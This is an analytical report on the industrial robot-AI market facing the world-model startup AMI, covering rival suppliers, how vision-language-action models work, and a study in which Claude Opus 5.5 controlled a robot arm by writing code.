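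Rival companies have shared ownership of an important supplier before. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung all bought shares in ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print patterns on chips, and helped pay for its research. Their shares carried almost no voting rights, and ASML continued to sell to the whole industry. AMI could invite other carmakers to invest on the same terms as Toyota. That would ease suspicions of favouritism, but AMI will probably need its customers' production records to make its models work, which ASML didn't need for its machines.

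## Who already sells what AMI plans to sell?

Several companies already sell parts of what AMI plans to sell, though none sells a universal world model for industry. Skild AI, an American company whose software controls other makers' robots, has more than 60 paying customers. Physical Intelligence offers robot models through the kind of hosted API mentioned in AMI's pitch deck, and Siemens sells digital twins to factories. AMI also faces competition from general-purpose AI. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a robot arm far more reliably than two models built for that purpose.

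### How a vision-language-action model works

Many of AMI's rivals in robotics use vision-language-action models or close relatives of them. Such a model usually starts as a vision-language model, which has already learned from internet data how pictures and words go together. Its developers then train it on demonstrations, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the movements. The trained network is a policy, π, that turns what the robot sees and an instruction directly into the next few movements:

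(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ) = π(images, joint positions, instruction)

In the simplest version, training reduces the difference between the movements the model outputs and the ones the person made. If the person moved the gripper 3 cm to the left and the model's output was 2 cm, training shifts the output towards 3 cm. Models such as π0.5 use a more elaborate loss, which lets them produce one of several good paths around an obstacle instead of averaging a path to the left with one to the right and hitting it. When the trained model runs, the robot carries out the movements, takes new pictures and starts again.

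Suppliers could sell this method before anyone had a reliable planner because it needs no search. The demonstrations show the right movements, so the supplier doesn't need a model that predicts the result of every movement the robot might make. The network runs once for each group of movements instead of thousands of times, and the customer can give instructions in words. Most importantly for sales, a supplier can add demonstrations of one job until the model does it well enough to charge for, even if the model is poor at everything else.

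The method is weakest in situations its demonstrations don't cover. If small errors move the arm to a position that appears in no demonstration, the model has no example to copy and may make a larger error. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to test the robot, see where it fails and record more demonstrations of those situations. A new job may need another round of this work, whereas a planner could in principle accept a new goal without it. AMI's case to robot buyers depends largely on how much that work costs them.

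### Skild AI and Physical Intelligence

Skild has announced the largest revenue of these robot-model companies. Its annual run rate passed $100 million ten months after its first commercial deployment, according to Skild AI's *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics*. A run rate usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Skild was taking in about $8 million a month and had not yet earned $100 million. Popa (2026) reported in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* that the company's 2025 revenue was around $30 million.

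According to Popa, the software runs on hundreds of robots. If that means fewer than 1,000, Skild earns over $100,000 a year per robot. That is a lot for software alone, so the revenue may include hardware, installation or engineering work. Skild attributes 10% of its revenue to mobility and 4% to "Fetch solutions", and doesn't break down the other 86%. If much of the money pays for installation, customers are buying a working robot more than a model, and to serve them AMI would need far more staff than a research laboratory has.

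Skild's newest model, S1, came out in August 2026 and learns a task from one video of a person doing it. Skild reports success rates of 96% on tasks in the training data and 66% on new ones. It also says that one video is as useful as about 380 training examples. Recording that many examples at two minutes each would take nearly 13 hours, so S1 already reduces the retraining work that AMI hopes to avoid. But a 66% success rate is too low for a production line, and Skild acknowledges that some jobs will need further training to reach the necessary speed and reliability.

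S1 has little to do with the $100 million. *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026) reports that Skild tested S1 at Nvidia's factory in Houston and plans to deploy it by 2027. The Japanese company Mitsui is piloting it in commercial kitchens. In its main factory project, Skild is working with Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn to deploy two-armed robots that assemble Nvidia's Blackwell computers. These robots use Skild's broader software, Skild Brain, and Skild says that the work changes with every product cycle. AMI might have hoped to win this kind of job.

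Skild can also reach customers through established robot makers. ABB Robotics and Universal Robots are working to build its model into their machines, according to AAP's *Skild AI Expands Generalized Robot Intelligence Across Industries*. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026) reported that two of AMI's backers, Nvidia and Bezos Expeditions, joined the $1.4 billion round that valued Skild at more than $14 billion.

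Physical Intelligence, founded in 2024 by former Google DeepMind researchers and academics, is closer to AMI's position. In October 2026 it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion, although people familiar with the company said it had no revenue (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Investors are therefore willing to pay a great deal for a stake in a robot-model company before it has sales, so AMI's own lack of revenue shouldn't stop it from raising more money if its research goes well.

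Physical Intelligence opened its API to outside developers that same month. A customer uploads demonstrations, trains a model on the company's computers, and sends the model camera images over the internet to get movements back. Actor, a company in Utah, uses the models in a driverless wheel loader that fills a dump truck on a commercial job. Almond, which builds two-armed robots, spent four days improving a model that smooths the edges of Almond's robot parts. Some early users had trouble with their network connections.

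### Companies that sell whole robots

Figure, in California, makes humanoid robots and the software that controls them. Its customer BMW is a carmaker, the kind of company LeCun named as an early customer for AMI. Figure says in *F.03 Arrives at BMW* that its previous robot, which loaded sheet metal, contributed to the assembly of 30,000 cars at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. The number of cars doesn't show how many robots took part or how often someone had to help them.

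BMW Group calls the deployment a success and announced in June 2026 that the newer Figure 03 would start sequencing parts, which means arranging them in the order the assembly line needs. But BMW is still testing where the robots can add value, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. It is still working this out after a year's experience with humanoids, so AMI has probably not missed its chance there.

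Sales elsewhere are small. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), Agility Robotics sold no robots and had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026, then listed on the US stock market that November at a valuation of $2.5 billion. It has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but the buyer is a related party and shipping starts in 2027. The founder of LinkerBot, another robotics company, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and that only a few thousand are doing work. Most of the others are for entertainment.

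A company that sells complete robots could still shut AMI out. Sacra warns that manufacturers may prefer one supplier for the robot, its software and its installation, since that supplier can tune all the parts together and is responsible for any failure.

### Google and the industrial suppliers

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models extend Google's general-purpose AI to output robot movements. Sacra lists the robot makers Boston Dynamics, Agility and Apptronik as partners, and notes that Google can reuse Gemini's safety work and cloud business. Google can also afford to sell robot models cheaply for years if they bring customers to its cloud.

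Google owns a second competitor, Intrinsic, which makes software for industrial robots. In June 2026 Intrinsic showed a prototype of a modular robot workstation for assembly (Dotson, 2026, *Intrinsic unveils next-gen accessible modular automated industrial AI robotic assembly*). Intrinsic's development software, Flowstate, lets engineers combine reusable skills, such as grasping or inserting a part, and test the result in simulation. Intrinsic is working with Trinity Automation and MartinSystems, integrators that install automated equipment for factories. An integrator already knows the plant and its managers, and AMI would have to find partners like these or do the installation itself.

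Siemens may be the more serious rival outside robotics, because its equipment already controls many plants. According to *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels* (Daws, 2026), the company is developing robots that unpack deliveries and AI agents that schedule production, and its digital twins will check each schedule before the factory uses it. AMI's basic idea is also to check a plan in a model before carrying it out. But engineers can inspect the equations in a conventional twin and can't do the same with AMI's model, so AMI's predictions have to be accurate enough to make up for that.

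| Supplier | What it offers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Skild AI | Software for other makers' robots | Over 60 paying customers |
| Physical Intelligence | Hosted models that customers train for their own robots | API in beta testing |
| Figure | Humanoid robots with their own software | Testing a new task at BMW |
| Google DeepMind | Robot models built on Gemini | Partnerships with robot makers |
| Intrinsic | Software and a design for robot workstations | Workstation is a prototype |
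| Siemens | Factory software, digital twins and robots | Twins on sale, unpacking robots in development |

None of the robot companies has shown a model of a chemical reactor or a jet engine, so they do not compete with AMI in much of its planned market. In self-driving cars, specialists already use world models every day. Sacra cites Wayve, which checks its driving systems with a generative world model called GAIA-3, and Waabi, which trains its driving software in a simulator. These specialists could have the best data and customer relationships in that industry before AMI arrives.

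### Claude controls a robot arm

LeCun argues that systems built on language lack the world model they would need to plan in the physical world. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested such a system on a real robot. They connected Claude Opus 5.5 to a Franka arm with three cameras and let it control the arm by writing code, with no demonstrations or training for the tasks.

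At the start of each trial, Claude receives an instruction and camera images. It writes a program that measures the objects and produces a list of waypoints, each with a position and angle for the gripper, an arrival time, and a command to open or close. Ordinary robotics software converts the list into joint movements and rejects any that are too fast or out of reach. After the arm moves, Claude receives new images and writes the next program. The software has no ready-made routines for grasping, pushing or placing, so Claude works these out from geometry each time.

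The researchers ran each of 12 tasks nine times, spread over three copies of the robot. They compared Claude with π0.5 and with FLUX 3 Action, a world-action model from Black Forest Labs. World-action models typically learn to predict upcoming video and the robot's movements. The table gives successes out of nine and Claude's average time when it succeeded.

| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude's time |
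|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a Rubik's cube to the left of a bowl | 5 | 9 | 9 | 94 s |
| Put a cube and a banana in a bowl | 9 | 9 | 9 | 182 s |
| Put all the red things in a bin | 5 | 7 | 9 | 192 s |
| Pack canned food into a bin | 2 | 7 | 9 | 208 s |
| Put the lemons and the orange on a plate | 0 | 0 | 9 | 190 s |
| Put every tool except the hammer in a bin | 3 | 2 | 9 | 403 s |
| Pour blue cubes onto a plate | 1 | 5 | 7 | 235 s |
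| Put a bowl on a plate | 2 | 0 | 7 | 484 s |
| Nest cups inside the largest one | 1 | 3 | 9 | 262 s |
| Pick up a yellow cube | 2 | 7 | 9 | 320 s |
| Push four cubes into a row with a spatula | 0 | 0 | 9 | 601 s |
| Cover cubes with cups, then uncover the yellow one | 0 | 0 | 9 | 226 s |
| Total out of 108 | 30 | 49 | 104 | 280 s on average |

Being able to reset the arm inflated Claude's lead. The arm stops when it detects an unexpected force. Claude could then reset it and continue, but for the other two models the stop ended the trial. Without resets, Claude succeeded in 94 of 108 trials (87%), a fairer figure to compare with 45% for FLUX 3 Action and 28% for π0.5.

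Neither rival in the comparison had extra training on these tasks, although customers normally give a vision-language-action model such training and Physical Intelligence's API exists to provide it. Several of the tasks, such as leaving the hammer out, also reward understanding more than dexterity. All three models succeeded every time at the simple job of putting a cube and a banana in a bowl. π0.5 took 26 seconds and Claude took 182, so a factory with one simple, repetitive task would choose π0.5.

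General-purpose models are improving quickly at robot tasks. Bagherieh and colleagues tested several on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, without training them for robots. Opus 5.5 succeeded 82.8% of the time, compared with 35.2% for the older Opus 4.5 using the same software. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 85.6%, while the leading vision-language-action model on the public ranking scored 49.2%. The four strongest general models did worse when given ready-made grasping and placing routines, because the routines hid mistakes that the models could otherwise have seen and corrected. That should worry companies that sell libraries of robot skills.

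### Does this refute LeCun?

It refutes the claim that a language-based system can't plan physical actions at all. In one trial, a bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grasp. Claude slid a plate up against the bin, then pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. In another, it worked out that a bottle was 4 cm out of reach, tipped the bottle towards the arm with a wooden spoon and picked it up by the cap. These choices are hard to explain unless the model can to some extent predict what a push will do, whether or not it does so the way LeCun thinks it should.

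LeCun could reply that Opus 5.5 is no longer a pure LLM, because it also takes images. The researchers' own tests give him some support. When they replaced the camera images with written descriptions, success in simulation fell from 75.8% to 36.8%. Words evidently leave out details a robot needs, such as whether the gripper lines up with an object. But this helps LeCun's theory more than AMI's business, because the models AMI has to compete with already take images, and customers won't care whether they are pure LLMs.

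His better reply is that the test didn't require Claude to work out the arm's mechanics and rarely required it to react quickly. Bagherieh and colleagues gave Claude a geometric description of the arm, along with software to calculate its movements. Objects on the table mostly stayed still while Claude thought, and it couldn't change a movement once the arm had started. Thinking took up three-quarters of the average trial. A robot that has to catch a slipping part needs a prediction within a fraction of a second, and a small JEPA could provide one much sooner than a large language model can write a program.

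The reply is weaker for process plants. If a kiln needs new settings every ten minutes, a model can take three and a half minutes to produce them. Simple geometry can't describe a kiln's behaviour, but many plants already have simulations, and an LLM could run one to compare settings, much as Claude used the robotics software. The Apple study didn't test this or include a JEPA, so it can't show which approach would control a plant better. AMI should assume that industrial buyers will try the LLM first, since they can buy access to one today.

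### What Meta gives away

Meta has made AMI's approach available to competitors. Zholus and colleagues released every RoboJEPA model, along with the code for training them and running them on robots. The training datasets are public too, so another company can repeat the work or build on the finished models. It would first have to check that the licences for the models and the data allow commercial use.

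The cost of computing power wouldn't keep many competitors out. A training run of 10²³ operations, the top of the range that RoboJEPA's scaling formula was used for earlier, would cost about $210,000 if a rented graphics chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour. Even a small robotics company could pay for that. Failed experiments and researchers' salaries would cost much more, but Meta has already paid for many of the failed experiments and published what it learned.

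AMI therefore can't charge much for a JEPA that only works as well as Meta's. It has to earn money from a clearly better model, customers' data or engineering work. RoboJEPA's success rates on a real arm leave plenty of room for improvement. The free release also saves AMI some work, because its engineers can read the code and customers who try RoboJEPA will understand what AMI is offering.

The danger for AMI is that a company with better access to customers builds on Meta's release first. Siemens or Skild could, without AMI's help, adapt an open JEPA to the equipment it already supplies.

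### Is it a mistake to start with research?

AMI's rivals with robots in the field are collecting data that AMI lacks. If Skild has 300 robots that each work eight hours a day for 250 days a year, they would produce 600,000 hours of recordings annually, about 90 times as much as RoboJEPA's training set. Nearly all of it would show robots repeating movements they already know. But if 1% showed something unusual, such as a torn box or a part in the wrong place, that would be 6,000 hours of new situations, almost as much as Meta gathered from 23 datasets.

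Skild AI accepts part of the argument that field data is too narrow, since thousands more recordings of a robot opening the same bottle cap teach the robot little. It therefore combines recordings from many jobs in one general model, which then needs less training for the next job. Sacra thinks this cycle is one reason AMI may accumulate data more slowly than Skild. How well this works depends on whether customers let Skild combine their recordings, and manufacturers with trade secrets may refuse.

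Deployment also teaches a company which problems matter. Skild's robot cooked its first egg after a week, but the company needed another two months to make it work reliably with different eggs and kitchens. Customers kept changing parts and rearranging workstations, and Skild says this is why it built a model that learns from one video. It also points out that a robot with 99.9% accuracy is useless on an assembly line if it works ten times too slowly. A laboratory that measures only success rates could spend years improving the wrong thing. (Skild has an obvious interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound.)

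There is also a good case for AMI's order of work. This Week in Robotic Learning points out that OpenAI had no customer feedback in 2019 and that outsiders would have struggled to see what it was doing. Customers ask for improvements to products they know, and a laboratory with 60 customers will put some of its best engineers on repairs and installation. But the same newsletter raises the concern that general world models have no obvious buyer, so their developers get very little feedback between "nothing useful" and enormous success. OpenAI could at least let the public try a text model cheaply, which AMI can't do with a model of a steelworks.

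Early sales have not made the robot companies safe either. Agility has sold very little, and a general-purpose model that needs no demonstrations has now outperformed specialised ones on many tasks. Because AMI has nothing to sell yet, it avoids spending money on installing technology that may soon be out of date. Tutova (2026) reports in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* that Skild co-founder Abhinav Gupta expects robots to spread one deployment at a time. If Gupta is right, most factories will still have no supplier when AMI is ready to sell.

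A latecomer may also catch up on data without having robots at customers' sites, because it can record people at work before it sells any robots. Figure says its robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without its recordings of human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Experience can also help quickly. Bagherieh and colleagues found that Opus 5.5's success rate on 42 simulated two-armed tasks rose from 26.4% to 57.6% after it attempted each task once and kept notes.

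These shortcuts are much less useful for engines and chemical plants. A head-mounted camera can't film the inside of a reactor, and the records belong to the plant's owner. Skild and Figure have no head start there, but companies that have supplied control systems for decades do. AMI could reduce their lead before its model is ready by sending a few engineers to one plant to record what happens when operators change the settings. The recordings would be useful whatever model AMI builds, and the engineers would find out early whether the plant's managers want the model.
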